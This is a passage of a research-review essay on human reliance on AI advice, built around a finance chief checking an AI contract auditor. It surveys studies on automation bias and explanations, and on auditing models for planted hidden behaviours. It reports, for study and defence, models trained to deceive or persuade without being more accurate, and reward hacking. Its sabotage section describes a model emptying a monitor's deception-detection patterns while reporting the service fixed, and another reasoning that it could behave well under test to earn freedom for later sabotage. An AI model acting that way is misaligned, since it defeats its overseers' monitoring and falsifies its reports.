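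If the auditor writes "the terms are standard" beside the warehouse contract, the finance chief would have to know what other warehouses agree to in order to check it, which is harder than reading the contract. If it instead writes "clause 14 caps the warehouse's liability at $2 million", she can find the clause in three minutes. She also knows the warehouse usually holds $9 million of goods, so she can see that the cap is too low even if the auditor rated it acceptable.

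The second explanation helps her even if it is unfaithful. The auditor may have passed the contract because the supplier was on the approved list, but the cap in clause 14 is still too low. She can check a statement about the contract without knowing how the auditor reached its verdict, though the check gives her evidence about that contract only. Checking one such statement for each of the 400 contracts would take 20 hours at three minutes each, while reading them all would take 600 hours at an hour and a half each. A junior colleague could do the checks in three days.

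She would still be checking only what the auditor mentions. To limit omissions, she could ask the company's lawyers to list the required clauses in advance. The auditor would then have to quote every definition and exclusion that bears on liability, or state that it found none.

Lane and colleagues' earlier paper gives weak evidence that people test reasons they can check. The researchers tracked evaluators' mouse clicks. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more overrode the recommendation more often, especially if they were given a rationale. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

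### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

If checkability matters, the same kind of explanation should help with some tasks and not others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a visual puzzle, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes, with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

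In the first of three studies, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation. People who questioned Claude Opus 4.5 in the experiment by Carro and colleagues also became more confident but not more accurate.

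The other two studies gave each group of 20 students a different kind of support. The researchers chose ten questions so that the AI system was right on six and wrong on four. They counted how often students accepted right advice and how often students replaced wrong advice with the correct answer, which the researchers call error recovery.

| Task | What people saw beside the AI system's answer | Accepted right advice | Recovered from wrong advice |
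|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people with written explanations recovered from wrong advice less than half as often as people who saw probabilities (13 of 80 times against 30 of 80, with 20 people per group and four wrong answers each). The difference across the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The groups also received answers from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network for the probabilities, so the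 mistakes may have been harder to spot in one group than in the other.

If the gap is real, its value depends on how often the system errs. Suppose an auditor is right about 380 of 400 contracts and the finance chief behaves as the students did. With written explanations, she would correct about 3 of the 20 wrong verdicts and reject 60 of the right ones. With probabilities, she would correct 7 or 8 of the wrong verdicts and reject 92 of the right ones. Catching about four more wrong verdicts would be worth 32 more needless disputes if a missed clause can cost millions and a lawyer can settle each dispute in an hour.

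On the LSAT questions, the explanations helped. People who read them were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the answer. They were the only group more accurate than the AI system, which scored 60 per cent. The paper also reports that their higher recovery rate was statistically significant, but it prints the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, so the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

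Readers can check a written explanation of a written argument fairly easily, because they can compare each step with the text. Checking a written explanation of a visual pattern is harder, because they have to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is one reason for the contrast between the studies, but caution that the studies also differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations. ChatGPT-5, which answered the LSAT questions, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities would be a poor warning of errors.

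The result is encouraging for the finance chief, because a contract is more like an LSAT question than a grid of shapes. But the students failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers, even though they had the whole question on the screen.

Cohen and colleagues have also softened a broader claim. In the abstract of an earlier version, they wrote that people's ratings of trust, confidence and clarity poorly predicted how well people and AI systems perform together. They now write that such ratings do not always predict the quality of decisions. On the LSAT questions, people gave their highest ratings to the explanations that helped them most. So if an executive finds an explanation clear, that is weak evidence that it helped her, but it doesn't show that she was misled.

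### Reading the evidence instead

If an explanation helps mainly by pointing to something a person can check, the auditor could show the executive that material directly. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use evidence when they also have an explanation. Each of 208 participants looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and a figure for how certain the system was. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict.

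Participants named the documents as the most useful source whether the system was right or wrong, with or without an explanation. They used the documents less often when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort if people can tell which explanations are flawed. The answer about the warehouse did not seem flawed, so the finance chief, following the same habit, would not have opened the contract.

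People who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, and people who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents. The study does not establish whether the trust or the reliance came first. It also measured usefulness by asking people, who may find a document useful without making better decisions because of it.

Warren and colleagues changed their design after a trial with five people. Participants had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers then asked participants whether they would use the system's verdict or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. The trial suggests that people will read evidence if it is short and in front of them, but are much less willing to fetch it. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system's answers came with links to sources, and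 people opened any of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

The finance chief would therefore probably do more checking if the auditor printed the text of clause 14 beside its verdict than if it printed "see clause 14".

### Wrong reasons for right verdicts

A reader who checks an AI system's explanations will find mistakes in them, and must then decide whether a mistake makes the verdict less trustworthy. MIT Solve later began using an AI screening tool and had people review its work. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that the reviewers agreed with 70 of the 80 decisions they audited. But in 53 per cent of the cases where the tool and the reviewers both rejected a proposal, the reviewers thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong.

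Someone who threw out every rejection with a faulty reason would have thrown out about half of the rejections that the reviewers agreed with. If the finance chief finds that the auditor misread the notice period in the warehouse contract, she should correct the error and check the remaining reasons before deciding whether to reject the verdict. The error is also a reason to check the notice periods in other contracts.

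People may also reject advice because a reason looks improper. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI system 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. People might react the same way to an AI auditor that disclosed that it relied on the approved-supplier list, which would give its owner a motive to train it to mention something else.

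### Explanations that argue for the wrong answer

A language model can argue for almost any conclusion. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to justify a wrong answer about how two sentences relate. The first says that two young boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The second clearly follows from the first, but GPT-4 had to defend the label "neutral", meaning that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

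GPT-4 wrote that the second sentence is accurate but not a comprehensive summary, because it leaves out the clothes and the path. Every detail is true, but the argument depends on judging whether the sentence is complete instead of whether it follows. GPT-4 then dismissed the label "contradiction" as clearly wrong, which is also true and makes GPT-4 seem to have considered the alternatives.

The same substitution would be hard to notice in a contract report. The finance chief wanted to know whether the warehouse would pay for goods it destroyed. "The liability clause complies with company policy" doesn't answer that question, because it could be true if the policy requires only that a contract have such a clause. She can guard against this by writing down her question before reading the explanation and then checking whether the explanation answers it.

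Danry and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive deceptive explanations are. People judged whether news headlines were true, then saw a language model's classification with an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did, and misled people more than a wrong classification without an explanation. They were less persuasive when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion, so a reader can partly protect herself by asking whether the stated reason would be enough to establish the verdict. This question helps less against a false reason that would establish the verdict if it were true, and to catch one she has to look at the contract.

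The researchers in both studies asked for the misleading text, and a company has no reason to ask its auditor for any. But Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary training can have a similar effect. They trained language models on questions about long passages and on programming tasks, with human approval as the reward, and then had people judge the answers in limited time. The trained models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people that their answers were right, so people approved more wrong answers. The researchers had not tried to make the models deceptive, so a supplier's good intentions would not rule out this effect. Those models are old by now, and the size of the effect in a current auditor is unknown.

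### Deciding before reading the advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which give people a chance to form their own view before they see an AI system's explanation. Some participants had to make a decision before they saw the system's advice, while others had to request the advice or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a supplier that follows its users' preferences would tend to remove those designs.

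Deciding before seeing a model's prediction does not by itself keep people from abandoning correct decisions. Participants in the loan experiment by He and colleagues also decided first, but those with the GPT-4 agent rarely kept a correct decision when the prediction differed from it.

People seem less likely to adopt an AI system's answer when they are confident in their own. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI system adopted its answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they had the lowest confidence in their own, and 35.9 per cent of the time when they had the highest. But confidence makes people less likely to take good advice as well as bad, and these students were right only 37 per cent of the time on their own.

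The finance chief knows contracts well, so her first judgement is more reliable than the participants'. She could go back to opening ten contracts at random, and write down a verdict and a reason for each before reading the auditor's report. The report could not then have influenced her verdicts, and any disagreement would show her where to look. But she would learn mostly about ordinary contracts. If two of the 400 are bad, a random sample of ten has only a 5 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

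## Experiments with auditors, doctors and managers

Most participants in the loan, puzzle and debate experiments were students or lay people, but people who receive AI reports at work are usually professionals in the field covered. Experiments with auditors, doctors and executives suggest that experts are somewhat less likely to accept bad advice, but that they also reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

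### Auditors who discount a machine's warning

A bank has to estimate how much of its lending it will never recover and set that amount aside. Setting aside more lowers its profit, so its managers may prefer a low estimate. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested what auditors do when their own firm has evidence that such an estimate is too low.

An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. Each played the lead auditor of an invented bank. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million because its managers had overvalued the property securing its loans. The managers had used only the two most aggressive of the three property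 price indices that the audit firm examined.

Some participants read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system, Amadeus. The evidence was identical, and both groups read that the firm approved of the source. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version, loan officers used their own judgement and a mixture of methods, and in the other, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly. The managers said they were confident in their figure and preferred not to change it, and each auditor then proposed an adjustment.

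| How the bank updated its property values | Average adjustment when people supplied the evidence | Average adjustment when the AI system supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement and various methods | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Market data applied uniformly | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

The source of the auditors' evidence made a statistically significant difference only when the bank's method looked systematic. In that case, auditors who received evidence from the AI system proposed adjustments 43 per cent smaller than auditors who received the same evidence from people. Both groups had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its method looked systematic, but this opinion reduced their adjustments only when the opposing evidence came from the AI system.

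Distrusting the machine made these auditors less sceptical of the bank, even though such distrust may feel like professional scepticism. An auditor who discounts the firm's evidence still has to accept some figure, and the main alternative was the one the managers wanted. The same thing could happen to the finance chief if her auditor reports that a haulage contract overcharges the company and the head of procurement answers with a neat spreadsheet. If she discounts the finding because software produced it, she relies instead on the person whose work the auditor was checking.

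The result is less certain than the averages suggest. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With everyone included, the combined effect of source and method was not statistically significant. Only 4 per cent of the participants had used AI on an audit, so some of their caution may have come from unfamiliarity. They also could not question Amadeus, so the experiment does not show whether a conversation would have changed their minds.

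The auditors also thought the bank's managers would be harder to convince with the AI system's evidence. This belief did not account for the smaller adjustments, and it may be mistaken. *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* describes an experiment with managers. When a proposed adjustment fell within the range they expected, they were willing to concede more if AI had generated the evidence than if human specialists had.

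### What a more specific explanation changes

If auditors discount an AI system because they cannot see how it works, a fuller explanation should help. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested this with 98 audit managers, who had an average of seven years' experience. They considered a case about an insurer's reserve for future claims. The insurer expected people to drive less than before the pandemic and so have fewer accidents. The audit firm's specialist expected a smaller drop, and by that estimate the reserve was $28 million too low.

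Everyone read the specialist's outline of its method and assumptions. Some also read a section on the specific factors behind its forecast of how much people would drive.

| Explanation | Average adjustment with a human specialist | Average adjustment with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief outline | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Outline and specific factors | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

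With the brief outline, the managers again gave less weight to the AI system than to the human specialist. With the specific factors, the gap disappeared, partly because they relied more on the AI system and partly because they relied less on the specialist. Commerford and Holman interpret this to mean that people judge evidence by its source when they have little to examine, and by its content when they have more detail. The overall pattern fitted their prediction, but neither change was statistically significant by the usual standard when tested on its own.

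The extra detail changed how much auditors relied on the evidence, but the experiment can't show whether it made them more accurate, because the case had no known right answer. If the reserve was $28 million too low, the detail moved the average adjustment closer to the right figure for the AI system and further from it for the human specialist. If the insurer was right and no adjustment was needed, the effects were reversed. The detail brought both averages closer to the right figure only if that figure was between about $14.7 million and $17.5 million.

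An executive could easily mistake greater reliance for better judgement. A supplier of audit software might show the finance chief that customers act on more of its findings when each comes with a page of reasons. That would be good if the findings were right, but lay people in other experiments also accepted more wrong advice when it came with an explanation. The finance chief should therefore ask how often customers rejected the wrong findings.

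Holmstrom (2021), in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, examined another possible remedy, which is to involve auditors in producing the result. Senior auditors assessed a company's estimate of its future warranty costs against a higher figure from their own firm. Some saw the spreadsheet calculation behind the firm's figure, while others saw only a predictive model's inputs and output. Some also chose an important input themselves, while others read that their team had chosen it.

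Auditors who chose the input felt more strongly that the figure was theirs, a feeling psychologists call psychological ownership. In the full sample, neither ownership nor the opacity of the method had a clear effect on reliance. Among auditors with experience of similar tasks, those who used the opaque model without choosing an input relied on its figure less than the others did. Holmstrom found this difference only after separating participants by experience, so it needs confirmation in a new sample.

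Holmstrom held the firm's figure constant, so any extra reliance came from the auditor's part in producing it. If the finance chief helped write the rules her AI auditor applies, she might trust its verdict on the warehouse more, even if the AI had never opened the schedule at the back.

### When the distrust is about the auditor's own skills

Experienced auditors may also discount AI because it makes their skills seem less valuable. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors, who mostly ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. The researchers asked some to write about their weakest skills and others about their strongest. All then assessed an aggressive assumption that a client's managers had used to value an asset.

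A human specialist advised the auditors that the assumption was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version, but the advice relied more heavily on AI in some than in others. Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount it in this way.

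Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports that the researchers recruited participants through audit firms in the Netherlands and had them work on paper, in person, to prevent distractions. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

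As in the bank experiment, auditors who discounted the advice were more likely to accept the managers' aggressive figure. Writing for a few minutes about something unrelated to the case changed how they treated identical evidence, so at least part of their distrust did not depend on the quality of the evidence. But the experiment included only good advice, so it could not test whether the exercise would make auditors equally receptive to bad advice.

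### Professionals who follow a machine's mistakes

Auditing firms also worry that their staff will trust AI too much. Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how firms deal with automation bias, complacency and the loss of skills, and found that the firms planned to control where staff use AI tools and to train early-career auditors.

Much of the research on automation bias began with aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and recommended actions, and others without. The computer was usually right but occasionally missed a problem. When it did, students with the computer noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. Failing to respond to a problem because the computer gave no alert is called an error of omission.

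The computer also sometimes recommended the wrong action. Participants followed these wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted them. This is an error of commission. The finance chief made an error of omission when she opened no contracts because the report flagged nothing serious. She would make an error of commission if she cancelled a sound contract because the auditor had misread its notice period.

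Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They linked the bias to attention, since people doing several tasks at once tend to look away from the one that a machine seems to be handling.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much experience helps. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into the standard categories for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

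| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to choose the correct category, but they still chose the wrong one in more than half of those cases. The figures do not measure how they would have read the same images alone, so the suggestion may not have caused some of these errors.

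Experienced reviewers show their value only when the AI system is wrong. A company that judged its reviewers only on cases the system got right would see no reason to pay for experience. This is one reason to include some known faults in the work that reviewers check.

### Doctors with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent test of whether training helps. In this randomised trial, from June to August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also use conventional reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

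Doctors who received only error-free recommendations named the wrong leading diagnosis in 9.5 per cent of cases, compared with 23.9 per cent for doctors who received some flawed ones. A broader score for the quality of their reasoning was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second.

These averages understate the harm from each error, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, doctors in the second group must have named the right diagnosis in only about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. They still did much better than someone who copied every recommendation, partly because not everyone read the recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

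The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have been better off without ChatGPT. The gap between the groups reflects both the harm from bad advice and the loss of the good advice that the other doctors received. Even after 20 hours of training, the doctors did not catch the errors reliably.

A later trial tested a way to help doctors decide when to be suspicious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how 72 doctors with AI training used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though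 the plausible range for the true effect was 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The finance chief could similarly have other models give each of the 400 verdicts a traffic-light rating, then check the red ones first. The ratings would not depend on what the auditor says about itself, but they would help only if the other models caught errors that the auditor missed. The trial's planted errors were clinically significant, so they may have been easier to catch than an overlooked definition in a schedule.

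Doctors can also get too little from a good system. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 50 doctors in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources. Some doctors with access may have rejected good suggestions, or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. The overall scores do not distinguish between these explanations, but they show that adding a human reviewer to an accurate system does not guarantee a result as good as the system's own.

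### Executives who forecast a share price

Auditors and doctors have professional standards for weighing evidence. Executives often have to act on forecasts without such standards, and they can now discuss those forecasts with a chatbot. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano et al., 2025), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, reports an experiment with nearly 300 executives and managers. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants saw a chart of the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half discussed the share with their peers.

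The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more conservative, and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers gave people a strong sense of assurance.

This experiment is closer than the others to the finance chief's interview with her auditor, because the participants were executives and chose their own questions. But the result on accuracy is weaker than it might seem from the number of participants, because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month, so there was only one outcome to check the forecasts against. If the price had risen much more than it did, the optimists would have forecast better, and the same conversations would have looked helpful.

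The rise in confidence does not depend on what happened to the share price, and it matches the rise among people who questioned Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison with peers also suggests a precaution: before the finance chief takes the warehouse answer to the board, she could spend ten minutes with a colleague who has not read it. The colleague might ask what happens if the warehouse burns down, which the auditor had no reason to raise.

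### How the same person can make both mistakes

One person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, though they seem like opposites, because each depends on how much effort or conflict the machine's advice would cause her. The auditors who discounted Amadeus had a competing figure, and accepting the machine's evidence meant a dispute with the client. The students in the cockpit could stop checking the gauges because the computer seemed to be monitoring those already. No experiment here varied only the effort or conflict involved, so this explanation is an inference from comparing the experiments.

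Trust also depends on what a person has seen the system do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. The radiologists, by contrast, first saw ten correct suggestions. An executive may therefore trust an auditor too much during a good first month, then too little after its first embarrassing error, although its accuracy has not changed.

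Higher stakes can make that loss of trust worse. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found that a record of high but imperfect accuracy increased reliance on an algorithm less than on a human adviser, and that the gap was wider for financial reporting decisions than for operating ones. The finance chief might accept her auditor's record when choosing which suppliers to call, but demand near perfection when its verdicts support a figure in the annual accounts. It is reasonable to set a stricter standard for the accounts, but she should hold her deputy to the same standard.

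How a system is described also affects how much people rely on it. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, told some auditors that their firm's system for valuing a patent learned from new data, and told others that it followed fixed rules. When the economic outlook was very uncertain, auditors relied more on the system described as learning. The same happened in a second experiment with people playing accounting managers. Learning may be a real advantage in a changing market, but the participants had only the description to judge by. A supplier could therefore make executives more willing to follow its AI auditor just by describing it as a system that learns.

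The finance chief's two mistakes in reviewing an audit report can add up rather than cancel out. Suppose that 20 of the 400 contracts are bad and the auditor flags 15 of them. If she accepts every pass, 5 bad contracts get through. If procurement then talks her out of a third of the correct warnings, another 5 get through, and the company keeps half of its bad contracts even though the auditor found three-quarters of them. She could reduce the second loss by having her deputy remove the auditor's name from each warning and mix in warnings from the company's lawyers, so that she judges the clause before she knows who objected to it. To find the 5 bad contracts that the auditor passed, she would still have to check some of the contracts without a warning.

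## Tests of AI auditors on faults planted in advance

The finance chief can check the contracts the auditor passed, but if only a few of those are bad, she may read dozens of sound ones before she finds a mistake. Asking the auditor doesn't help, because neither of them has the right answers. She can instead plant faults, as in the test with deleted price caps. A planted fault is an error or hidden behaviour that someone puts in place beforehand to test whether an auditor finds it. If a lawyer writes damaging clauses into copies of ten sound contracts and the finance chief adds the copies to the batch, she knows the auditor should flag those ten.

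### What ten planted faults can show

Suppose the auditor catches 70 per cent of faults, and catching one makes it no more likely to catch another. The chance that it finds all ten is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 3 per cent. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the auditor catches more than 70 per cent of faults like these. The same arithmetic applies to real faults. If the batch contains ten bad contracts, an auditor with a 70 per cent catch rate will almost certainly leave at least one in place. It would need a rate of 93 per cent to have an even chance of finding them all.

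A test with ten planted faults gives only a rough measure of an auditor's catch rate. If the auditor finds seven, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the range to 60–78 per cent.

Planted faults also let her estimate how many real ones remain, which she couldn't learn by asking the auditor why a contract passed. Suppose the auditor finds seven of the ten planted faults and 14 genuine ones. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those 14 are about 70 per cent of the total, so the batch contained about 20 genuine faults and about six remain.

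She has to count false alarms too, since an auditor that flagged every contract would find all ten planted faults. Suppose the auditor flags 70 per cent of bad contracts and 5 per cent of sound ones. In a batch of 20 bad contracts and 380 sound ones, it flags 14 of the bad and 19 of the sound, so 42 per cent of its flags are correct. If it flagged 30 per cent of sound contracts, the same 14 discoveries would come with 114 false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that audit reports give an auditor's detection rate and its false-alarm rate together or not at all.

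Like the price-cap test, these calculations assume that planted faults resemble real ones. If real faults are harder to find, more than six bad contracts remain. The auditor might also recognise the copies as a test, perhaps because ten suppliers appear twice in the batch, and examine them more closely than the rest.

### AI systems that investigate other AI systems

Researchers have tested AI systems that audit other AI systems by training a hidden behaviour into a model and challenging the auditor to identify it. Marks and colleagues proposed this method, the auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The planted objective in their game was reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

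Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports similar tests of AI agents, including one that played the same game as the human teams. This agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it says. It found the objective in 13 per cent of runs, and often stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent.

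Another agent did much better when researchers told it which behaviour to look for. In 88 per cent of runs, it wrote tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent searched for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. The finance chief can expect a similar difference between asking her auditor which contracts lack a price cap and asking whether anything is wrong.

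Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters its users, another invents citations, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit their behaviour when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run, it wrote ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

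| What the agent could use besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Users' messages written by the model under test, with a helper's prompts | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's own answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

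Conversation alone revealed the planted behaviour in about a third of runs. It worked best for behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery. The most successful tools did not ask the model about itself. For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic's staff had to write a user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. That suggested what to test, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

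The attempt to make models honest did harm because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed those false leads. An executive who presses an AI system to confess its mistakes might get invented ones for the same reason.

*AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten. A finance chief would soon stop reading an auditor's findings if nine out of ten were false.

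The correct answers in these tests can be uncertain, because a model may not reliably show the behaviour planted in it. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their main models, versions of Llama 3.3 70B, showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the original. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a stricter check of 13 models from the collection, apparently smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. If an auditor reports no hidden behaviour in one of the other six, it may be describing the model accurately.

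The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models in *AuditBench* and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Evidence that an AI auditor's summary left out

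In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another, produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each version. A researcher who did not know which versions were which then had two hours to study the results.

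He classified all five models correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do once in 32 attempts on average. He raised no false alarms, but two benign models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The AI auditor's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report on the other two saboteurs left this evidence out. Those two models' average scores did not stand out because the benign models also misbehaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

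"No serious problem in 400 contracts" is also a summary. The finance chief could ask for the auditor's notes on every contract, sort them by how serious the concerns are, and read the 20 worst. She might find a note that the auditor could not open the schedule to the warehouse contract, a fact the report omitted.

In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. It emptied the lists of patterns that the service used to detect deception and other misbehaviour, then wrote that the service was fixed. An executive who read only that message would have had no reason to object.

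The researchers did not train the saboteurs to conceal themselves, so the result may not apply to a model that conceals itself. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that a request might be a test and refusing it could earn trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. A model that behaved this way without writing down its reasoning could pass the audit.

### How interpretability tools read a model

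If a model might hide what it is doing, an auditor can examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model converts words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. These numbers are difficult to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into parts that people can label. Researchers first record activations while the model processes a large amount of text. They then train a small network to convert each list of numbers into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild the original list from the few entries that are not. In a common version, training minimises

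(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the entries in the longer list)

where the entries are never negative and λ sets how strongly training favours small sums. Because the network can use only a few entries at a time, many of them come to represent something that recurs in text, such as legal language. Researchers call these entries features. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages in which it is most active and describes what they have in common.

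When the contract auditor reviews the warehouse agreement, a feature for limits on liability might activate at the liability clause, and a feature for approved suppliers might activate at the warehouse's name. The second feature would show that the system had registered the supplier's status. Showing that the status decided the verdict would also require suppressing the feature and finding that the verdict changed.

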